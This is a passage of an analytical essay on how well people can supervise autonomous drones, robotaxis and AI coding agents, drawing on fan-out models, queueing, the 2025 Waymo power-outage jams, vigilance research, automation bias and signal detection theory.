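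Random answers move the average towards 50 per cent. In Tinghög and colleagues' footbridge case, the rise from 15 to 25 per cent would result if about 29 per cent of hurried people had answered at random. But the same amount of guessing would have lowered the switch case figure from 59 to about 56 per cent, and it rose to 66. So guessing alone can't explain the pattern, although it may contribute to it.

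Quinlan and Cohen criticise the whole literature on related grounds. Researchers usually infer how people reasoned from the answers they gave, which works only if nobody makes mistakes. If a utilitarian misreads the question and gives the deontological answer, researchers cannot distinguish them from a deontologist. To measure consistency, an experimenter would have to give the same people the same cases several times, with and without load, and count how often they contradicted themselves.

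People contradict themselves even without extra load. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. On new patients, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein say the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians applied their own methods inconsistently. Having to remember what three other drones are doing is unlikely to make people more consistent, but the dilemma experiments do not show how much less consistent it makes them.

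The main danger in a takeover is that a busy supervisor overlooks a relevant fact. The supervisor may weigh privacy against safety perfectly well and still decide badly because they didn't see the clinic's sign. Tinghög and colleagues found suggestive evidence of this with a puzzle they used as a check. People imagined drawing a jellybean from one of two bowls and winning if it was coloured. The large bowl had 100 beans and was labelled 9 per cent coloured. The small bowl had 10 beans and was labelled 10 per cent coloured, which made it the better choice. Among people who had to wait before answering, 18.3 per cent chose the large bowl, compared with 33.8 per cent of those in a hurry. Presumably many of them saw more coloured beans in the large bowl and paid too little attention to the labels.

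On the other hand, people under load still seem to notice a moral consideration they have just been shown. In *Dual processes and moral conflict* (2017), Białek and De Neys found that people who gave deontological answers while memorising a pattern of dots still sensed the conflict with the utilitarian answer. But the text of a dilemma mentions both the five lives and the one, and a drone supervisor's screen shows no such text.

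### From the page to the control room

A written dilemma leaves out most of the supervisor's work, because the writer has already picked out the facts that matter and participants only have to weigh them. In Suter and Hertwig's experiments, people read those facts before the clock started. If a drone's supervisor had 30 seconds in all, the 27 seconds the students spent reading would have left only three seconds to decide. Rehren notes that time pressure may often reduce comprehension rather than prevent careful reasoning. That makes haste a poor way to test the dual-process account, but for a supervisor, poor comprehension is just as harmful as poor reasoning.

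Participants in dilemma experiments are also told the outcomes as certainties, such as that the stranger's body will stop the trolley. The drone's supervisor has to guess whether the man is the thief and whether the footage would ever reach his employer. The supervisor can also look for a third option beyond the two that participants are given, such as keeping the drone high until the man has left the clinic. Thinking of that option takes attention, so load might make the supervisor less likely to find it. An experiment that offers only "yes" and "no" could not detect this effect.

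Quinlan and Cohen report that when five professional philosophers examined a widely used set of moral dilemmas, they found that fewer than half posed the intended choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

People may also act differently from how they say they would. Quinlan and Cohen describe an experiment in which two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one, were wired to an electroshock machine. Participants learned that the five mice would receive a painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to divert it to the single mouse. Among participants who faced the real cages, 16 per cent left the button alone, while 34 per cent of those who only read about the situation said they would. Surveys intended to measure people's moral leanings did not predict who would press the real button. An employer who chose supervisors by their answers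 to written dilemmas might therefore learn little about how they would act on duty.

The mouse experiment at least gave participants something to act on and a real deadline. Triage experiments, in which people decide under pressure who gets treatment first, come even closer to the supervisor's job. The dilemma studies can establish only that, once people know the facts, a moderate cognitive load or a short deadline does not usually change which option they favour. This is mildly good news for takeover, and it suggests that designers should worry less about how long the supervisor has to weigh the options and more about whether the supervisor has the facts at all.

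### When a fast judgement can be trusted

Some professionals judge very well at speed. Klein and colleagues studied firefighting commanders in the 1980s, expecting them to compare two options before acting, but the commanders usually considered only one. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, thought of a plan, and ran through it in their heads. If it seemed to work, they carried it out. If it didn't, they adjusted it or moved on to the next most plausible plan. In another study that Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but interviewers eventually identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

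Klein, who had spent his career studying successes like these, and Kahneman, who had spent his on the errors of intuition, wrote their paper together to find out where they disagreed. They ended up agreeing that skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues to what is going on and enough opportunity to learn them. Burning buildings usually show some sign before they collapse, and fire commanders attend many fires. Long-term political forecasting lacks such cues, and experienced experts do no better at it than people who read newspapers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback must be immediate and accurate.

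Morally sensitive decisions in a control room meet neither condition well. A supervisor who takes over twice a month makes 24 such decisions a year and gets little feedback on most of them. If the supervisor has the man filmed, they may learn within the hour whether he was the thief, but they will probably never hear that he lost his job. If they leave him alone, they may get no feedback at all.

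One-sided feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling each patient's tongue, without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. Supervisors who hear about every thief they catch but none of the people they harm could become just as sure of their own judgement. Kahneman and Klein warn that people can't tell a skilled intuition from a bad one by how confident they feel.

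It is also unclear what would count as getting a moral decision right, whereas a building either collapses or stands. Even if the man turns out to be the thief, filming him may have been unjustified, given what the supervisor knew and how many innocent people would be filmed on the same grounds.

Fast moral judgement can still be useful in everyday cases, which people have practised since childhood with other people's anger and gratitude as immediate feedback. That is probably why a supervisor can see at a glance that a drone should not film through a bedroom window, and McDowell's comparison of virtue to perception is most convincing in cases like this. Professionals are often skilled at one part of their job and not at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. A surgeon who has dealt with hundreds of bleeds may rightly trust a first impression of how fast a vessel will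 empty, but their impression of what life a patient would find bearable deserves much less trust unless they have followed patients for years after surgery.

Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise an unfamiliar situation as a mark of real expertise. If a drone can circle safely, an operator's vague feeling that something is wrong is reason enough to halt, even if it is a poor basis for deciding what to do next. A surgeon using a robot can't safely pause during a bleed, so the surgeon and the patient should settle as much as they can beforehand.

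Practice could improve the fast judgements that remain. Supervisors might work through 24 recorded cases in a day or two, a year's worth at two a month, and compare their decisions with what happened afterwards. But somebody would first have to find out what became of the people in the drone footage, including those who turned out to have done nothing. If the only feedback were the reviewers' opinions, supervisors would learn to predict those opinions.

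## How many systems one person can supervise

The supervisor in the drone example watches four drones at once. If every drone had its own supervisor, a police force with 20 drones in the air would need 20 supervisors, about as many people as it would need to fly them by hand. The drones might fly more safely that way, but autonomy saves labour only if one person supervises several machines.

Each extra machine takes attention away from the others. A supervisor who looks at four drones in turn can give each 15 seconds a minute, but with twelve drones this falls to five seconds. Each takeover also interrupts this monitoring, and in a larger fleet more will have changed by the time the supervisor resumes it.

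### Fan-out

Engineers call the number of machines that one person can operate effectively "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to put it right. The machine therefore occupies the operator for a certain share of each cycle, and fan-out is 1 divided by that share:

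*share of the operator's time = interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)*

*fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Suppose a drone can search for 120 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and giving the instruction takes 30 seconds. While one drone searches, the operator has time to instruct 120 ÷ 30 = 4 others, so one person can operate five drones.

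Five is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that the drones need help strictly in turn and that interaction time stays the same however many there are. Olsen and Goodrich doubt the second assumption. Before instructing a robot, an operator has to choose which one to help, understand its situation and plan what it should do. The first two steps take longer with more robots, and Olsen and Goodrich think understanding the situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else, whatever the robots can do. If running several drones raised the interaction time from 30 to 40 seconds, the fan-out would fall to four.

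Moral supervision needs a different measure of neglect time. A drone that could search for 20 minutes without help would have a fan-out of 41, but it might start profiling somebody at any moment in those 20 minutes. Its neglect time measures how long it can search well unattended, which has little to do with how soon a morally sensitive decision comes up.

The time budget gives a better figure. In the earlier example, the supervisor had 30 seconds and needed 21 of them to understand the situation, decide and halt the drone, which left nine to notice the problem. If checking each drone takes three seconds, the supervisor can watch at most three, and can't watch the other two while deciding about one.

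### Adding the time that machines wait

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a machine spends waiting for help:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

With 30 seconds of waiting, the fan-out in the example falls from five to 120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 3. The waiting time is the time a machine spends in a queue while the operator is busy with another machine, plus the time it waits because the operator has lost situation awareness and doesn't know that it needs help. The machine also waits while the operator works out what to do, but the published formula includes that delay in the interaction time.

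Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four armed drones on a mission against air defences. Each person did an easy half-hour session, with seven events that forced a change of plan, and a hard one with 13. Delays from lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Lost awareness accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easy session and 72 per cent in the hard one. Including the waits from the hard session in the formula reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display.

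Under the most automated display, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The operator's role was close to that of a moral supervisor on the loop, and this arrangement still lowered the predicted capacity by 36 per cent. Another display showed upcoming busy periods and suggested how to reschedule them. People who used it became so absorbed in adjusting the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

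With only three people for each display, the exact percentages mean little. Cummings and Mitchell also counted time as a loss of awareness whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, although some of those operators may have been thinking. Drones waited a long time for people who were not visibly busy, but without SAGAT-style questions the experiment can't establish why.

The more recent *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the formulas are too generous. In its study, both of the commonly used fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could manage. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can, and its own model predicts a larger shortfall as the two times diverge. An operator who returns to each drone after 60 seconds, although it could work alone for 120, gets a fan-out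 of only 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3. Returning early wastes effort in task supervision, but a moral supervisor may be right to check drones sooner than the search requires.

Experiments have produced a wide range of limits. According to Cummings and Mitchell, operators in earlier simulations controlled from one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, depending on how much the machines did themselves. Several studies agree more closely on how busy an operator can be, finding that performance suffers significantly once people are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the example, each drone takes a fifth of the operator's time, so three drones take 60 per cent and four take 80 per cent. The limit is therefore three again, even without allowing for waiting.

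### How a queue grows

Machines can wait a long time for an operator who is busy only 90 per cent of the time, because decisions come up at irregular times. Two may arrive within a few seconds of each other after a quiet ten minutes, and the operator can't use the quiet minutes to deal with them in advance.

The simplest model of this has one supervisor who takes decisions in the order they arrive. They arrive independently of one another, and the time each one takes varies randomly around an average. The mean wait before the supervisor starts on a decision is then

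*mean wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × average time per decision*

where the load is the share of the time that the supervisor is busy. If a decision takes 30 seconds on average, the results are as follows.

| Load | Decisions per hour | Mean wait | Share that wait over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 seconds | 30% |
| 70% | 84 | 70 seconds | 52% |
| 80% | 96 | 2 minutes | 65% |
| 90% | 108 | 4½ minutes | 81% |

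The number of decisions less than doubles between the top and bottom rows, but the wait becomes nine times as long. If a drone needs a decision within one minute and the supervisor takes 30 seconds to make it, the drone would miss its deadline in nearly a third of cases at half load and in four-fifths at 90 per cent.

The model suits a large fleet. With four drones, at most three can be ahead in the queue, and a drone waiting for an answer might not raise a new question, so the waits can't grow as long. In a fleet of any size, though, if a manager saves money by keeping supervisors busy nearly all the time, the machines will have to wait or act without an answer.

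### Requests that arrive together

All these figures assume that machines need help independently of one another, but machines in the same place often meet the same difficulty at once. Suppose 20 drones need a decision at the same moment, and each decision takes 30 seconds. The last drone waits nine and a half minutes, and the average wait is four minutes and 45 seconds, slightly longer than at 90 per cent load. Yet if no other decisions arise in a ten-hour day, the supervisor's average load is under 2 per cent. Anyone who looked only at that average load would conclude that the supervisor could take on many more drones.

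*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives an estimate that 19,072 remote operators would be needed for all driving in the United States, assuming each car needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. But an emergency could produce 147,000 requests at the same time. Even if every operator were on duty, each would have seven or eight cars to help, and the last cars would wait more than half an hour.

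*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, 2019) analyses requests that arrive in large batches and bases staffing on the probability that they exceed what the staff can handle. This is a better basis than the average wait, but it still depends on a guess about how large the batches will be.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But a car sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. The agent advises the car but does not drive it.

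Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The first signals failed around noon, and for hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal. The agents fell behind, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a response. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and sent cars to park or return to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

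Most of the crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and attributes the delays to a backlog created by a "concentrated spike" in requests. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

Waymo initially treated the number of stoppages as confidential, but later disclosed 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Some reports took this to mean that more than 1,500 cars had stalled, which can't be right if only 829 were there. The figure also includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car later drove on by itself. People had to fetch the remaining cars.

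Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency-services hotline 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The outage therefore overwhelmed both the agents who could move the cars and the hotline staff who could have told them which cars to move first. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the roads, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

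The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's traffic jams looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. The order in which agents answered requests mattered because some stalled cars were blocking others, and a car in the middle of a jam could not move until someone had cleared the car in front.

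Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask less often. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, its representatives apologised and described a new system for prioritising problems. They would not say how long cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have more capacity to respond. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that the representatives could not say how many extra staff Waymo had hired for surges, and that from July a state law would require companies to connect emergency services to a person within 30 seconds.

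The changes did not prevent another jam on 4 July 2026, when crowds and traffic around the city's fireworks display immobilised dozens of Waymo cars. More than 30 got stuck in the event's car park. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that Lurie then asked the state to make companies prove that they can cope with large events. Marking areas that have a power cut does not prevent jams caused by fireworks crowds, and the next mass stoppage will probably have another cause.

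### From traffic to moral decisions

The cars in San Francisco sent agents questions about traffic. An agent who confirmed that a junction was clear did not have to weigh one person's rights or welfare against another's, although the delays greatly affected people's welfare.

Morally sensitive decisions can also come in batches. Suppose a protest march passes beneath 12 drones, and each drone finds someone who fits a description. A supervisor who takes 30 seconds to decide whether each drone should film would need six minutes for all 12. If the drones start filming by default after 30 seconds, the supervisor can make only one decision in time, and the other 11 people lose their privacy.

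This failure would be much harder to detect than the one in San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped and sent requests, so anyone could see that nobody was answering. The drones would keep filming without blocking any streets, so a mayor would have no reason to call about them.

Moral decisions are also harder to settle all at once. Waymo could notify every car in an area that the power was off, and that one fact resolved most of their requests. A supervisor could similarly forbid all profiling during the march. That would be quick and would protect 11 innocent people, but if the twelfth person was planning an attack, it would protect that person too.

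### More staff

Extra supervisors help most when they draw decisions from a common queue, because one of them is usually about to become free. In the simple model, if ten supervisors share a queue and are each busy 90 per cent of the time, the mean wait is about 20 seconds, compared with four and a half minutes for one supervisor at the same load.

But a supervisor who takes the next decision from a shared queue will often get a drone they have not been watching. A picture of the junction gives an agent most of what they need to deal with a dark traffic light, but in the case of the man outside the clinic, the supervisor would have to learn from a handover what the drone had been doing.

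Waymo (2026) reported that it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in February for 3,000 cars. If all 829 cars in the affected area asked for help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, the company would need about 415 agents to deal with every request within a minute. Most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day, and idle supervisors are inattentive. A reserve that Waymo could call in from other work would cost less. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 study of fan-out, has asked the federal government to require backup remote operations for major failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). A reserve could have helped in San Francisco, where the problem lasted for hours, but it could not have arrived in time to help with the march.

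Outsiders can't tell whether a company has enough staff because they don't know how many requests come in. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, summarizes seven American companies' answers to questions about their remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often those staff intervene. Even a company with enough staff to answer promptly may give wrong answers. The same document describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information.

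### Triage

Triage means answering the most urgent or important requests first. Suppose a supervisor receives a request from a drone that will film a crowd in five minutes, and just afterwards one from a drone that will film a child in 45 seconds. If each decision takes 30 seconds and the supervisor handles them in order of arrival, the second is finished after 60 seconds, 15 seconds too late. If the supervisor handles the second request first, both decisions are in time.

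Someone or something has to decide the order in which the operator attends to the machines, and Olsen and Goodrich compare three methods. A system can show the machines in a fixed rotation, which takes no effort but may leave the most urgent one until last. It can show them all and let the operator choose, which takes more time as the fleet grows. It can also calculate which machine most needs attention, but this can go wrong. In their example, a security system ranks cameras by movement and, during a storm, shows the guard only waving trees.

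A drone can calculate its own deadline, so decisions can be sorted by urgency. Sorting them by moral importance would require the machine to recognise what matters morally, and the pattern is based on the assumption that it can't. When there are more decisions than a supervisor can make, the ranking determines which people get no human decision. A rule that puts children first, for example, makes adults more likely to be left out. People should debate such a rule in advance, since the supervisor will have no time to question it during the march.

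### Fewer requests

Waits grow so steeply at high load that removing a few requests can shorten them a great deal. In the table, cutting requests by 22 per cent, from 108 to 84 an hour, reduces waiting by 74 per cent.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars make, which makes sense for dark traffic signals. The cars had already crossed thousands of them, and many of the checks were a precaution from the company's early days. Removing requests about moral decisions has a drawback, because no human then makes those decisions at the time. The safest requests to remove are those that supervisors have almost always answered the same way after looking properly at each case.

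The designer can also make late answers less harmful. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Senator Markey that if no remote specialist responds, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. A good safe state lengthens the time budget, which makes a queue more tolerable. But hundreds of vehicles pulling over at once may fill the available space, and drones that wait by circling over a march do not move away from the people below.

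### Limits on fleet size

Regulators could also limit the number of machines per supervisor. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* mentions that China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, a rule it has since loosened. At that ratio, if every car asked for help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait one minute. At Waymo's ratio in February, about 43 cars per agent, it would wait 21 minutes. But the Chinese ratio would have required 1,000 agents for Waymo's 3,000 cars, which would lose most of the saving in labour.

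A company's fleet can also outgrow its staff without any change in how the company works. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,488 driverless cars by November. Waymo recalled all of them because some had entered closed motorway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. If it still had 70 agents on duty, each would have had about 64 cars. The company may well have hired more people, or its cars may need less help, but a safe ratio in one year is weak evidence that the ratio will be safe the next year.

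A national ratio also doesn't limit how many machines are in the same place when something happens there, which is the cause of the trouble. Twelve drones spread over 12 towns would rarely need decisions at the same moment. Limiting the number of machines in each district would therefore do more to prevent batches of simultaneous decisions than limiting the whole fleet, though the supervisor would then have to keep 12 towns in mind instead of one.

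Drills could help set how many systems one person may supervise. Legal scholars have proposed that regulators make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive. A regulator could go further and let a company run only as many machines in an area as its staff had managed in such a drill. For drones that film within 30 seconds of picking somebody out, the limit above a crowd might be one per supervisor.

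## Why supervisors miss rare events when there is little to do

A supervisor with a single drone may watch for hours without having to make a decision, and people are bad at this kind of watching. Psychologists call the ability to monitor for rare but important events "vigilance", and its decline during a watch the "vigilance decrement".

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943, the British Air Force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job, in which people watched a clock hand move in regular jumps and had to report its rare double jumps. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that accuracy dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes of the two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Later experiments have mostly found the same pattern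 in group averages, but few individuals follow it closely, so no single time limit will suit every supervisor.

Some theories blame the vigilance decrement on boredom, which lets the mind wander. Others hold that watching a quiet screen is hard work and uses up mental resources that people can't easily replenish. Grier et al. (2003) cite studies in which people rated the workload of vigilance tasks as substantial, and add that the tasks can be highly stressful. They think these findings fit a decline in mental resources better than a decline in arousal.

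Both kinds of theory have some support. Attention has declined faster in more demanding tasks, but people have also done worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once. In one study that Hemmerich and colleagues cite, performance fell under low and high mental load but not under medium load, though this result has not always replicated. Either way, employers shouldn't count a drone supervisor's quiet hours as rest.

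The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters make people keep a pointless watch. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that it also appears in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. But they mention a study in which people's ability to detect cancer in mammograms did not fall with time. Mammogram readers must judge every image and know that a life may depend on it. The stakes can be as high for a drone supervisor, but most of what the supervisor sees requires no judgment.

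### Trusting a system that is usually right

People who watch a machine that nearly always works also come to trust it. Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has usually been right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treats the two as overlapping effects of how people divide their attention.

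Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A supervisor who is steering one drone by hand may stop checking the three that have been working reliably. Automation bias causes errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. For example, a supervisor may assume that a drone with no warnings on its display is doing nothing questionable. It also causes errors of commission, when people act on the system's bad advice. A supervisor may have a man filmed because the drone gives him a match score of 0.93, although he is obviously 20 years older than the thief.

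According to the review, experts are susceptible to both complacency and automation bias. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, so telling supervisors to stay alert will probably achieve little.

Greater reliability makes the problem worse because checks find mistakes less often. Suppose a supervisor checks 200 of a drone's planned actions per shift. If one action in 100 is wrong, the supervisor can find about two mistakes per shift. If one in 10,000 is wrong, there is about one mistake every 50 shifts. Attention drifts under such conditions, as it did in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when the safety driver of a self-driving test car was looking away from the road before the car killed a pedestrian.

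The reliable drone is still the better one. Over 10,000 actions, the unreliable drone makes 100 mistakes, and a supervisor who catches 80 per cent of them lets 20 through. The reliable drone makes one mistake, so at most one gets through. But its designers can't justify using it by pointing to the supervisor, who is unlikely to catch that mistake.

Supervisors who trust a system to do its task can also come to trust its moral decisions. If a drone has correctly matched 10,000 people to descriptions, its supervisor has some reason to trust its matching. That record is no evidence about whether the drone should film a man outside a clinic, but a supervisor who has stopped checking the matches has probably also stopped noticing where the drone is filming.

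### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons why a supervisor might miss a morally sensitive decision. They may be unable to tell it from a harmless one, or they may require too much evidence before they act.

| | Supervisor stops the drone | Supervisor lets it continue |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is morally sensitive | Hit | Miss |
| The decision is not morally sensitive | False alarm | Correct rejection |

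Sensitivity, in this theory, is how well somebody can tell the two kinds of decision apart. The criterion is how much evidence they need before they stop the drone. A supervisor who lowers the criterion gets more hits but also more false alarms, while one with greater sensitivity can get more hits without more false alarms. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

*sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

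*criterion (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]*

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a supervisor stops 90 per cent of morally sensitive decisions and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the others. The *z* values are 1.282 and −1.645, so *d′* is 2.93 and *c* is 0.18. The positive criterion means the supervisor leans slightly towards letting the drone continue.

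Suppose a supervisor stops 90 per cent of morally sensitive decisions and 5 per cent of all others. If one decision in 1,000 is morally sensitive, then 100,000 decisions include 100 sensitive ones, of which the supervisor stops 90. The supervisor also stops 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of the 5,085 stops, or 1.8 per cent, are warranted.

At 200 decisions a shift, that means about ten needless stops per shift and one warranted stop every five or six shifts. Everybody notices the needless stops, because the search slows down and colleagues complain. The supervisor learns within seconds that the man with the suspicious bag was waiting for a bus. A supervisor who lets a sensitive decision pass may never hear about it. All the feedback therefore encourages supervisors to stop the drone less often.

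The table shows what happens if they raise their criterion while their sensitivity stays the same.

| Harmless decisions stopped | Sensitive decisions caught, of 100 | Needless stops, of 99,900 | Share of stops that are warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 73 | 999 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 100 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 21 | 10 | 68% |

This supervisor would have to miss about 70 per cent of the sensitive decisions for half of the stops to be warranted. Whether they should raise the criterion depends on how much disruption a needless stop causes. The supervisor in the top row makes 55 needless stops for every warranted one. If each delays a drone by 20 seconds, that adds up to about 18 minutes of delay for every sensitive decision caught, which seems acceptable to protect somebody from serious harm, but a surgeon could not accept that many needless pauses.

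### Rare targets

People become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, raised this problem for jobs such as searching luggage for knives or mammograms for tumours. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses rose from 7 to 30 per cent when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

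People are even more likely to miss rarer targets. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. If one decision in 1,000 is sensitive, sensitive decisions fall in the second range, and each kind, such as filming outside a clinic, would be rarer still.

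Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half the images showed cancer. Radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers during normal screening.

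*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects. Few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1 per cent. Still, the result suggests that people could have recognised many of the targets they missed if they had expected them.

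The shift was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. They mostly learned that there had been nothing to find, which made them expect nothing the next time. Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. In experiments by David Levari and colleagues in 2018, people who judged research proposals began to reject more of the ambiguous ones as unethical when clearly unethical proposals became rare. Caruso and colleagues note that people widen a category in this way when they classify items one at a time, but not reliably in visual search.

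A drone supervisor's job has elements of both tasks. A supervisor who reviews a list of planned actions and never learns the outcomes might grow stricter over the months. The supervisor in the example watches live video and hears about every needless stop, so they are more likely to grow lax.

### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly planes. On 23 March, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, the system classified a US Navy Hornet as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles shot it down, killing the pilot.

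The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. But the crew believed the plane was a missile coming for them, so waiting seemed likely to kill them.

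Friendly planes so outnumbered missiles that even rare errors could make many of the system's missile reports false. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the campaign and nine engagements with ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile reports would have been friendly planes. A crew who considered only the system's accuracy for each plane would have trusted it, even though the number of planes in the sky was a reason to doubt it. Nobody can work this out for the first time in under a minute, so training has to cover it.

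### People who oversee AI agents

Software developers increasingly supervise AI agents by checking the code they write. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect, a mistake that the check did not detect, in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

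The participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but often what they did could not have exposed the mistake. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but a charge followed by an equal refund wrongly left a nonzero balance. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

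Typing and mouse activity did not distinguish people who fixed a defect from those who missed it. Those who fixed it spent nearly twice as long on the task (10.8 minutes against 5.8) and spent more of that time not typing, presumably because they were reading and thinking. A manager who judged drone supervisors by how often they clicked could easily reward the wrong people.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

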